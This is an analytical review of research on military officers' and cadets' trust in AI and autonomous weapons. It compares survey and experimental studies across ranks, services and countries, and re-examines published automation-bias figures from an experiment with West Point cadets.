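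Familiarity with AI may also vary with rank. In Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes a lot of experimentation among staff officers but says that most senior officers are often "extremely naive" about AI. Naivety could lead to too much trust or too little. Experience does not clearly raise or lower trust either. Lushenko's conjoint article cites a review that found users' high initial trust in AI erodes as they see it make errors. It also cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007, who include most of today's cadets, are skeptical of AI.

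If officers become more wary of AI as they rise through the ranks, today's cadets will eventually be as cautious as today's colonels. If the colonels are wary because of when they grew up, the military will lose that caution as they retire. A comparison of cadets and colonels at one point in time cannot separate the effect of rank from that of generation.

Researchers could test whether rank changes trust by following the same people through their careers. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. Many of those cadets should now be junior officers, so asking them the same questions again would show how their attitudes have changed. The change could still be due to ChatGPT or the war in Ukraine, so researchers would also need to survey new cadets for comparison. Researchers could also compare people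 of the same age but different ranks. Some lieutenants, for example, are as old as many majors because they spent years as sergeants before becoming officers.

Sparrow argues that these differences matter whichever group is more trusting. Senior officers decide which systems to introduce, but younger people will often use them, so plans may fail if commanders assume that everyone shares their attitudes. He also warns against simply deferring to digital natives. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or they may no longer notice problems that worried their elders.

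### Rank within the war colleges, and the ranks outside them

The conjoint experiment allows a more direct comparison of ranks, because all the officers answered the same questions in the same month. Lushenko reports that trust varied only slightly by rank. He sees this as a sign of strong professional socialization, in which years of shared training and culture make senior officers think alike.

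A simpler explanation is that the officers, most of them field-grade, were too close in rank to show much difference in trust. A small difference between majors and colonels is weak evidence about the difference between lieutenants and generals.

The sample was also too small to rule out sizable differences between ranks. If the nearly 100 officers were split evenly among three ranks, and each officer's average rating varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, the margin of error for the difference between two ranks would be about 0.10, slightly more than the effect of full autonomy.

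Some newer work covers other groups but does not fill the gap. Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* studied general staff officers in Finland, who are trained for senior staff work and are mostly not generals. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, includes a survey of soldiers in combat branches. It had 11 respondents from the infantry and 5 from the artillery, all recruited through LinkedIn. The questions covered which of their tasks AI might change, not whether they trusted it. SCSP describes the results as a promising hypothesis.

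These studies are therefore least useful for judging the trust of generals, who approve new systems and set the rules for their use, and of sergeants, who will work with many of those systems every day. Lushenko calls for research across ranks and generations. A good start would be to give his five scenarios to sergeants, lieutenants, colonels and generals at about the same time, and to record their age, education and experience with AI.

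## Do service, job and country change trust?

An officer's job may influence trust in AI as much as rank does, because it affects who gets hurt when the AI is wrong. A soldier who calls in an air strike close to his own position could be hit by it, while a planner at headquarters who accepts a bad target may never meet the people it harms.

The best evidence on a single military job comes from joint terminal attack controllers, who accompany ground troops and clear aircraft to attack nearby targets, and the joint fires observers who help them by passing on information about the targets. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 controllers and observers from all the US services between 2014 and early 2015 to learn when people on the ground would rather have a crewed aircraft overhead than an armed drone, and why. They published the full study in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses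 to New Technologies*.

### Why strike controllers wanted a pilot overhead

Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that involved risk to the aircrew, to troops on the ground, to the mission or to civilians. Almost 90% preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) quote that figure in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* from the two researchers' *Foreign Affairs* article. Fewer respondents, 63%, preferred crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, a figure Askonas and Howard (2018) quote in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*.

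Part of the explanation is technical. Drone pilots see the battlefield through a sharp but narrow video image, which CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) calls a "soda straw". A pilot in a cockpit can take in the surroundings much faster, which matters when friendly and enemy troops are close together.

Controllers talked more about the pilot than the equipment. According to Schneider and Macdonald (2016), in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, they wanted a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of a pilot who flew low enough to be in danger and whose main job was supporting ground troops. More than 100 respondents wrote in a specific aircraft, although the survey had not asked for one. The A-10, a slow attack plane built for this work, received 48% of these mentions, and the AC-130 gunship 13%. The F-15 received 1%, so having a pilot on board was evidently not enough to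 reassure controllers.

When asked in interviews to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s and one with a pilot on board, controllers chose the single crewed plane. The remotely piloted A-10 was hypothetical, and controllers could reasonably have assumed that its pilot would see less. Their choice is therefore not clear evidence of principled resistance, even though the aircraft was the same. Askonas and Howard compare the question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between ten horseless carriages and one horse.

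### Was it only unfamiliarity?

Askonas and Howard, who himself directed air strikes in Iraq, argue that most respondents had too little experience with drones. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, tested this idea. Controllers who had served in Afghanistan or Iraq had similar preferences to the others, and so did those who had directed armed drones in combat. On average, respondents had worked with uncrewed aircraft in only 20% of the missions they controlled. Those above that average were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308).

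Personal contact was associated with a larger difference. Controllers had met the crew face to face before 12% of missions with crewed aircraft and 6% of those with drones. Among respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews, the share who preferred drones doubled, as did the share with no preference. The data are compatible with a benefit from familiarity but do not establish one. This difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.1146), and controllers who already liked drones may have been more likely to talk to their crews.

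Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that a drone can complete a mission, and trust as the willingness to use one. Their "confidence" is close to what Lushenko's surveys measure as trust, and their "trust" is closer to intended reliance. They could not determine how confident controllers must be before they want to use a drone.

Anderson and colleagues, most of whom had flown drones or worked with them, found several weaknesses in the sample. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which respondents refer people they know, so groups of friends with similar views may have had too much influence. Fires observers are not certified to control air strikes. About half of Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed planes, who may have favored their own kind of aircraft. These problems make the 90% figure a poor estimate for all controllers, but only a very large bias could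 turn a minority into a majority that size.

The critics also point out that Predator and Reaper strikes rose by about 75% in 2015, just as the survey closed. In the later battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning close enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them. This is strong evidence that controllers were willing to rely on drones in the situations that had worried survey respondents most. It is weaker evidence of what they preferred, because a controller under attack may have to use whichever aircraft is available. The controllers with the most drone experience were also concentrated in special operations units, and the survey did not identify them.

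A more basic limitation is that the study covered only people who direct or support air strikes. The researchers excluded pilots, expecting them to favor their own aircraft. The survey therefore describes what strike controllers wanted but cannot show that their job made them more wary than logistics officers or intelligence analysts.

### How a remote pilot differs from AI advice

The controllers' doubts were mostly about a distant person with a limited view, not about an algorithm, since a controller who works with a Reaper talks to its pilot by radio. One operator told the U.S. Air Force not to call her a drone, because "It takes a human to work with humans." Anderson and colleagues make the same point and quote Jim Mattis, then the U.S. defense secretary, who said that a drone has someone flying it, whereas AI is "fundamentally different".

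Whether those doubts would carry over to AI depends on what caused them. If controllers disliked the pilot being safe, they should like software even less, since it cannot be harmed at all. If the problem was the narrow video image, they might welcome software that combines several sensors.

The decision also differs, because respondents chose who would carry out an attack, whereas software like Maven recommends a target or a weapon and leaves the choice to an officer. Maven may well recommend a crewed aircraft, and a controller who insists on a pilot overhead could readily accept that advice.

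### Army, navy and air force

Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, but neither the main text of his 2026 article nor his 2024 account for West Point's Modern War Institute compares the services. As with rank, his sample of fewer than 100 officers would have been too small for an informative comparison.

The officers' ratings did not depend on whether a system operated in the air, on the ground or in space, but that does not show whether soldiers and sailors would rate the same system differently.

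Galliott and Wyatt's survey of Australian cadets provides better evidence on whether trust differs between services. In early 2019, they asked more than 800 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24, how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included potentially lethal robots. The questions described four levels of autonomy, and their exact wording is in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021).

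| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator | 3% | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6% | 7% |
| Decide how to use force in set areas, without direct oversight | About 32% | About 17% |
| Create and complete its own tasks anywhere, without human input | About 47% | – |

The 47% is an average across the three services, weighted by their shares of the sample. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons, but on these figures the unwilling are a majority only if people who were uncertain are counted with them.

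Opposition rose most between the second and third levels. The third description both introduced decisions about force and removed direct oversight, so we can't tell which change mattered more. The share who were fully willing fell only slightly between the third and fourth levels, from 15.8% to 13.2%.

At the highest level of autonomy, 41.9% of navy respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, compared with 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. With roughly 180 navy and 270 air force respondents, the margin of error for the difference between them is about nine points, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. Navy respondents were also more often uncertain, so their lower opposition does not mean they were more willing.

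The result is slightly clearer at the third level, where 14% of army cadets were flatly unwilling to deploy, compared with 7.8% in the navy and 9.3% in the air force. The difference between the army and the navy is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is one of many comparisons in the survey, so it could still be due to chance.

If army cadets really are more wary, service culture probably does not fully explain the difference, because the three groups had mostly trained together. The groups may have differed before they joined. Army cadets may also have been thinking about their future jobs, since many will lead small units on the ground, where a faulty armed robot could kill their own soldiers. They were more likely than the others to rate safety and accuracy as important. If future jobs were the reason, that would fit the strike controllers' concern about friendly fire, and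 job would explain the difference better than service.

Service and job are also hard to separate in the United States. Askonas and Howard note that Marine aviation had no armed drones in early 2018, so Marine controllers usually could not train with them. If Marine controllers trusted drones less than Air Force controllers did, the reason might be this lack of equipment.

### Australian, Dutch and South Korean personnel

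The Australian cadets' reservations were mostly about whether the robots would work properly. More than 86% said accurate targeting and identification was an important factor in their willingness to deploy, and 83% said the same of safety. Loss of human control was important to 75.5%, and accountability problems to 59.4%. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, conclude from the survey data that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". Their conclusion is fair, and suggests that most cadets' trust is conditional. But Galliott and Wyatt asked about armed robots, and suggest AI assistants in command posts as a subject for future research.

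In the Netherlands, Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, studied how samples of Ministry of Defense military personnel and civilians judged autonomous weapons. Both groups felt more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with a human operator and thought that autonomous weapons showed less respect for human dignity. They also attributed more agency, the capacity to think and plan, to the autonomous weapons, according to the publisher's summary of a book by Verdiesen (2021).

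This comparison is more relevant to AI than the American study of strike controllers, because it contrasts an autonomous weapon with one that a person operates remotely. It also suggests that military service does not remove common moral worries about autonomous weapons. Lushenko's 2026 article cites Verdiesen's thesis as an example of the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines, but these results give that claim little support. However, anxiety and dignity are not measures of trust, and a person can believe that a weapon will work perfectly and still find it degrading.

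The South Korean study has the opposite limitation, since it involves a real decision support system but not an AI one. For *Assimilation of military group decision support systems in Korea* (2017), Lee and Zo surveyed 248 current or former users of the Army Tactical Command Information System, which shares battlefield information and helps commanders make decisions. They tested whether the technology, the organization and the wider environment affected how fully the army adopted the system. They found that these factors affected adoption partly through "structural appropriation", which is roughly how users adapt a system's features to their own work.

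*(The) assimilation of military GDSS*, the thesis behind the study, describes a "vicious cycle of technical barriers" for users since the system entered service. It also examines the role of senior leaders, including whether they believed in the system and took part in adopting it. Technical barriers and leaders' attitudes could plausibly affect reliance, but the study measured how far the system had become part of the army's work, not whether soldiers believed its output.

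### Why comparisons between countries are weak

| Country | Who took part | When | What they judged | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 450 strike controllers and observers | 2014–15 | Crewed and remotely piloted aircraft | Preference |
| United States | Nearly 100 war-college officers | 2023 | Imaginary AI systems | Trust |
| Australia | More than 800 cadets | 2019 | Armed robots | Willingness to deploy with them |
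| Netherlands | Military personnel and civilians | Published 2017 | Autonomous weapons and drones | Moral values and perceived agency |
| South Korea | 248 current or former users | Published 2017 | A command information system | Adoption |

No two of these studies used the same question about the same kind of system. If Australians seem more wary than Americans, that could be because the Australians were asked about fighting alongside an armed robot, while the Americans were asked to rate their trust. Rank could also explain the difference. When Lushenko extended his survey to nearly 500 American cadets in November 2023, they trusted AI systems more than the war-college officers did, so comparing Australian cadets with American colonels would mix the effect of nationality with those of age and seniority.

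Wording alone can produce large differences. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which public opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and being more effective than remotely operated ones. They also cite a 2019 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 59% of Australian respondents opposed such weapons. That is 12 points more than the share of cadets who were unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous robots, but it is a smaller difference than the 21 points Horowitz found within one country by changing only the description. The gap between Australian civilians and cadets may therefore have little to do with military service.

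The year a survey was conducted also matters. Anderson and colleagues compare the strike-controller study to a 1940 survey of attitudes to aircraft carriers that was published in 1944. The Australian and Dutch surveys came before ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, and the American war-college survey came after both.

Comparing the effect of the same change within each country is safer than comparing overall levels of trust between countries. In Australia, cadets became less willing to deploy with robots as the robots gained autonomy. Dutch personnel were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with an operator, and American officers trusted fully autonomous systems least. This agreement is useful because the studies used very different questions and samples, although they concern autonomous systems more than software that advises a person.

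Lushenko says that evidence is lacking on how cultural differences affect military trust in AI. More recent research includes Miron and colleagues' study of senior British officers, Turunen and Keinonen's work in Finland and experiments on strike decisions in Israel, but these also differ in their questions and participants. Australia, the Netherlands and the United States are wealthy democracies whose forces often work together, so their similar reactions to autonomy are weak evidence about how officers in China or India would respond.

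## What reasons do officers give for holding back?

Researchers have to ask officers why they distrust a system, because two officers can both rate their trust in it 2 out of 5 for different reasons. One may expect it to misidentify targets, and would change her mind if tests proved her wrong. Another may object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even while expecting it to work.

A useful way to sort officers' reasons is by whether a better system would remove them. Better performance would address worries about errors, software untested in combat, and enemies who learn to fool it. It would not satisfy an officer who believes that a person must answer for every killing, that commanders have a duty to decide for themselves, or that the law requires a human decision. Only these objections are evidence of principled resistance, while worries about performance, however strong, are consistent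 with conditional trust.

### What the war-college officers wrote

In the conjoint experiment, Lushenko also asked officers to explain their trust in AI in their own words, anonymously and at any length. His article quotes about a dozen comments, with roughly as many about performance as about human control and oversight.

One officer reasoned that if China had adopted a system, it might have developed counters "which could compromise the tech". Others also felt less confident in technology that adversaries were using. These worries may help explain why the foreign adopter made no difference to the average rating, since adoption by a rival could have raised some officers' trust and lowered that of others.

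Several officers weighed the deaths a system would cause against the lives it would save. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, but would distrust a system that killed a thousand or more civilians to save a couple of soldiers. This is a moral reason for holding back, but not an objection to machines in principle, because a system that killed fewer civilians would address it.

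The clearest principled reason for holding back came from an officer who wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Another distrusted autonomous systems without human oversight. Both objected to handing decisions over to AI, but decision support leaves the decision to a person, so an officer could hold either view and still use Maven every day.

The officer who would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is", might still trust it a good deal. A careful engineer might also say that they would never fully trust any machine. The officer may also have meant something other than reliability. Balis and O'Neill explain in *Trust in AI* (2022) that traditional definitions of trust require a belief in the other party's goodwill as well as its competence, so some scholars think the word does not apply to machines. An officer who uses the word this way could never fully trust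 software, however accurate, but could still follow its recommendations.

Some reasons combine principle and performance. The officer who wanted precision above 95% in strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" was worried about accountability. Greater precision does not provide accountability, yet the officer named a level of precision that would make up for its absence. An objection that sounds like a principle can therefore be, in practice, a demand for high performance.

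Lushenko does not report how many officers gave each reason. He used the quotations to illustrate his statistical results, so they show that some officers hold these views but not how common the views are. Nearly all the comments refer to features the officers had been asked to rate, such as precision, regulation or contribution to the mission. Reasons the survey left out, such as distrust of the company that wrote the software, were less likely to come up.

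### How Australian cadets ranked their concerns

Galliott and Wyatt's survey of Australian cadets quantifies reasons, although the cadets chose from a list and were judging armed robots. Accuracy and safety ranked above human control and accountability, but cadets could call every item important, so they did not have to prioritise. Loss of control is also an ambiguous concern, because a cadet might object to a robot deciding whom to shoot or might fear that it would shoot her.

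Civilians who oppose autonomous weapons more often object on principle. Galliott and Wyatt report that opponents' most common reasons in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' surveys were that machines should not be allowed to kill and that the weapons would be unaccountable. In a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, the most common reason was that only humans should decide to end a life. The comparison with the cadets is rough because these reasons came from opponents, while all the cadets rated the list of concerns.

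The cadets also rated possible benefits of autonomous systems. Between 83% and 89% considered it important to reduce harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians, but fewer than 12% considered it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants. These answers give little sign that concern for the enemy lies behind the cadets' reservations. The cadets could still hold the common objection that death by machine violates human dignity, including that of enemy soldiers, because the question was about the amount of harm and not who inflicts it.

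### What British studies add

The British study that Lushenko cites as evidence about attitudes to AI is of little help on this question because its subject was human augmentation. This is the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or mental performance beyond normal human limits. For *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel online. Lushenko describes the participants as senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, where Britain trains officers for higher command.

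Miron and colleagues asked officers how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were when armed forces develop and adopt augmentation technology, and why. The principles, which the researchers had proposed in earlier work, included privacy, informed consent, accountability and respect for international law. Some also matter for AI advice, but informed consent mainly protects the person whose body or mind the technology alters. A high rating for accountability would show that officers accept it as a principle for augmentation, but not that they reject targeting recommendations when accountability is lacking.

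The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is closer to the subject because it examines AI in British battlefield command. It draws on published research and interviews with defense practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. Its main issues include the technology's limits, legal accountability, the role of private companies and how AI at the front turns war into data. It also predicts that AI will change military identity. These issues may well worry officers, but lawyers or the people leading AI adoption may have raised some of them.

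Balis and O'Neill also interviewed experts and users from defense, universities and industry, for a paper by the London think tank RUSI and the defense company QinetiQ. They conclude that commanders need to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, but that trust in the organization around it is the hardest part. On this account, an officer might hold back from accurate software because nobody has trained her to question it, or because her headquarters still works as it did before the software arrived. Training and reorganization might then help, but greater accuracy or a change of principle would not. QinetiQ helps customers develop and deploy new technology, so it has a commercial interest in the view that institutions are the main obstacle.

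| Reason for holding back | Where it appears | Would better performance answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and technical limits | War-college comments, Australian cadets, Alan Turing Institute | Yes |
| Enemy countermeasures | War-college comments | Yes, if the system withstands them |
| Too many civilian deaths for the soldiers saved | War-college comments | Yes |
| Untrained staff and outdated headquarters | Balis and O'Neill | No, but training and reorganization might |
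| Compliance with international law | War-college comments | Partly |
| Nobody to hold accountable | War-college comments, Australian cadets, Alan Turing Institute | No, though one officer would accept very high precision |
| A person should make the final decision | War-college comments | No, but decision support already allows for this |

Law falls between the two groups because it includes different kinds of rules. More accurate software can help an officer obey the rule to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it could not satisfy a rule that a human must control each use of force. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement to preserve such control, but states had not agreed on one when *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* appeared. The war-college officer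 who wanted international oversight to ensure compliance with international law did not say which kind of rule mattered.

### Blame, status and the expected answer

Officers may also have motives that they do not write down, most obviously fear of blame. The Cove's *Introduction* to the battlegroup, an essay on the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a command system built around one person who is accountable for success and failure. Staff and technology may help, but "ultimately the buck stops with the commander". If software marks the wrong house and the commander approves the strike, she will have to answer for it. She could therefore hold back to protect herself and sincerely describe her reason as a concern about accountability.

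Some of the war-college results fit this explanation. Regulation raised trust, and officers who favored congressional approval trusted AI more. Lushenko suggests that international rules may spread responsibility for civilian deaths, and notes that leaders who followed a machine's advice into a failed war could lose their posts. But an officer who cared only about the law would also prefer regulated systems, so the ratings do not separate the two motives.

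Fear of blame can also make officers follow the software's recommendations. An officer who rejects one that turns out to be right has to explain why she overruled it, perhaps with the software's log as evidence against her. Whether fear makes officers rely on the software too little or too much may depend on which mistake their superiors punish.

An experiment could help show whether officers hold back because they fear blame or because they believe it is their duty to make the decision themselves. Researchers could tell half the officers that a higher headquarters will take full responsibility for the software's errors. Those officers should be more willing than the rest to use the software if the reason is fear of blame, but just as reluctant if it is duty.

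Officers may also hold back because they feel AI threatens their status. Pfaff's worry that officers may cede professional authority to outsiders is partly about status, and some leaders want AI to change who works in a headquarters. Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, has called military headquarters bloated and too dependent on manpower, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. Staff officers who hear this have a reason to find fault with planning software.

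In the war-college ratings, officers trusted systems under shared control more than manual ones. This is evidence against a simple fear of replacement, since officers protecting their jobs should prefer manual systems. But shared control still leaves the officer in charge, so the ratings don't rule out a wish to keep authority while giving up tedious work. Lushenko's finding that cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did also fits the status explanation, since cadets have no position to lose yet, but their lack of experience with equipment failures could also explain the difference.

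Finally, officers may give the answer their profession expects. NATO and the US Defense Department have both presented human control as an ethical principle, according to *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* calls AI a test for the profession and argues that the profession must shape AI rather than be shaped by it. An officer who writes that humans must keep the final decision may have thought carefully about it or may be repeating what they were taught.

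### Signs that officers mean what they say

Officers also face professional pressure to favor AI. Knighton has argued that the side that adopts technology faster will win, and Lushenko expects the wish to please leaders to strongly affect how service members adopt AI. The safest answer for an ambitious officer is probably that AI is essential and that a human must stay in charge. The officer who would never fully trust AI added that it was "a big part of our future", which leaders would like to hear. The officer's refusal to fully trust AI is more credible because leaders would be less pleased to hear it.

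The officers' ratings are also consistent with their comments. They rated fully autonomous systems lower in a conjoint experiment, a design that makes the expected answer hard to guess. They were therefore probably not just giving the answer they thought was expected, though they could have invented their reasons afterward.

Some answers were too blunt to be recited doctrine. The war-college officer proposed trading civilians for American soldiers one for one, which an instructor would be unlikely to recommend. Galliott and Wyatt were troubled by the Australian cadets' lack of interest in sparing enemy combatants and called for more ethics training. These respondents were not simply trying to sound professional, which makes their other answers easier to believe.

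Even sincere reasons may be unstable. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues asked 62 US cadets to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war, then gave them advice from a robot or human teammate they had worked with for three months. The cadets explained their choices in writing, citing outcomes, duties to protect, personal values and trust in the teammate. Thirty changed their choice after the teammate recommended minimizing total deaths, and 28 of those changed it again when the teammate recommended protecting civilians.

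A cadet who gives a duty as her reason may therefore choose differently a few minutes later. She could still be sincere, because the advice may have drawn her attention to something she had overlooked. About half the cadets did not change their choice after the first recommendation. Tossell and colleagues were testing how cadets weigh lives, which is a separate question from whether cadets think a machine should make the choice. An officer could be unsure how many soldiers to risk for a village and still be certain that the decision belongs to her.

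## Do future officers follow advice that is wrong?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed 236 West Point cadets a series of aircraft pictures, with advice that was often wrong. Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so the answers were easier to score than choices about whom to sacrifice in an imaginary war, which have no agreed right answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 young members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. They call this the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although Belgian experiments on machine advice and moral choices qualify that claim.

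### One aircraft, nine conditions

A participant first learns to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. She practices on five pictures with no time limit and finds out after each one whether she was right. Then she sees ten more, five easier and five harder. She has only seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the aircraft is out of sight. On the harder pictures, one of the three features may not be visible at all.

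Suppose a participant decides that an aircraft is hostile. She then reads that a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, has identified it as friendly. She also reads that the teammate has "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task, or is still in testing and training. After a reminder of her first answer, she confirms or changes it.

Eight conditions combined two kinds of teammate, two descriptions of the teammate's testing, and right or wrong advice. In the ninth, the control, the participant learned that her team could not reach her, and her first answer stood. The software chose the condition at random, so a teammate described as well tested was no more likely to be right than one described as still in testing.

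All the cadets were taking West Point's required course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 finished the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The 702 members of the public came from a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues kept only those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

### How often did wrong advice win?

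The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against the guide to the three features. Cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and views of AI, the probability of switching was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

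The second pair of figures is about twice the first because it leaves out trials in which the AI was right. Each participant saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The 3.9% is based on 516 trials, which must include those where the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in half of them, the cadets made their 20 errors in 258 trials, or 7.8%. The public made 143 errors in about 796 trials, or 18.0%. These rates are nearly the same as the adjusted probabilities, so the adjustment itself changed little.

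Even 8.3% understates over-reliance, which counts only trials where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues do not report how often first answers were right, but cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public got 52%. If first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets had about 199 trials with a right first answer and wrong advice, and the public had about 414. Over-reliance would then be about 10% among cadets and 35% among the public, a wider gap than in either published pair of figures.

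The cadets' figure comes from only 20 errors, so it is imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted probabilities are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Recounting the refusals

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct AI advice, was almost as common among cadets (44.4% of trials) as among the public (45.1%). But their counts appear to include every trial in which the AI was right and the participant kept her answer, even if her answer was already right and matched the AI's.

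The published count is 229 refusals, but the AI's advice was right in only about 258 trials. Even if the cadets had guessed every first answer, they would have disagreed with that advice only about 129 times. Most of the 229 must be trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

Subtracting those agreements gives an estimate of the real refusals, if we assume that half of the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

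| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice (published) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with right advice (assumed half) | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right (from practice accuracy) | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, so a real chance to refuse | 59 | 382 |
| "Algorithm aversion" (published count) | 229 | 718 |
| Real refusals, after subtracting agreements | 30 | 304 |
| Share of right advice refused when it was needed | 51% | 80% |

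The first assumption may be slightly off. The adjusted analysis used 870 trials with wrong advice, which suggests that the AI was wrong about 47% of the time, after allowing for people who skipped some of the questions about AI. Refusal rates would then be 29% for cadets and 69% for the public.

The 53% figure fits the public's behavior better than an even split does. With an even split, the public would have accepted wrong advice 35% of the time but right advice only 20% of the time, which would be strange for people who could barely tell the aircraft apart. With the 53% figure, the rates are 37% for wrong advice and 31% for right advice.

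First answers may also have been less accurate in the test than in practice, because of the time limits and the partly hidden aircraft. If cadets were right only 70% of the time, their refusal rate would be about 46% or 63%, depending on the split, but either way still lower than the public's.

The estimate for cadets is uncertain, however, because it depends on about 60 trials. If the software had given them right advice in 240 trials instead of 258, their refusal rate would be 80%, the same as the public's in the table. By chance, the software would give right advice in 240 or fewer trials about 6% of the time. The recount therefore suggests, but does not establish, that cadets were better than the public at accepting good advice.

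Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, and took the similar rates as evidence against this. The recount suggests that their prediction may have been right. They also found that both groups refused good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. In the recount, cadets made the two errors about equally often, with 20 wrong switches and roughly 18 to 30 wrong refusals. The public still refused good advice more often, with 143 wrong switches and about 280 to 300 wrong refusals.

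The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a participant's first answer. Readers could calculate both errors exactly if first-answer accuracy were reported for each condition.

### Cadets listened to better-tested advisers

Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% of those from advisers still in testing. They switched about equally often for AI (6.5%) and human analysts (6.1%). Among the young members of the public, neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was AI or human had a clear effect. They switched 11.7% of the time for well-tested advisers and 11.4% for those still in testing, and 12.1% of the time for AI and 11.1% for human analysts.

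These rates are uncertain. The paper elsewhere reports overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the 6.5% and 11.6% in this comparison, and does not explain the discrepancy. The relative difference between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This reasonably describes what the cadets were trying to do, since it makes sense to listen more to an adviser that has passed its tests if you know nothing else about it. But the cadets were responding to a "well-tested" label, and the advisers with that label were no more reliable than the others in this study.

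This habit would help an officer if the tests resembled the war she is fighting, but it could mislead her if the software had passed its tests on tanks in open desert and she was using it to find trucks in a town. The experiment doesn't show whether cadets would notice that a highly recommended system was performing badly.

The cadets were more skeptical than the public that AI is on balance more accurate than people. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, whereas more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Despite these doubts, the cadets followed advice from AI about as often as advice from human analysts.

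### A little knowledge of AI

The public's results come from an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn (2023). In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they tested adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and city dwellers in Russia and China. They wanted to know whether people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot about it.

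They based this idea on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same holds for AI, people who know nothing about it would be wary of it, those who know a little would be overconfident in it, and those who know a lot would understand both its uses and its limits.

The researchers combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1, then estimated how often people at each level changed their answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. It varied more with familiarity alone, from 19% at the lowest level to 29% in the middle and 22% at the top.

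This curve shows how often people switched to the advice they were given, which is different from automation bias. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, someone who switches more often will accept more good advice as well as more bad advice. Someone who never switched would have no automation bias but would also refuse every useful correction.

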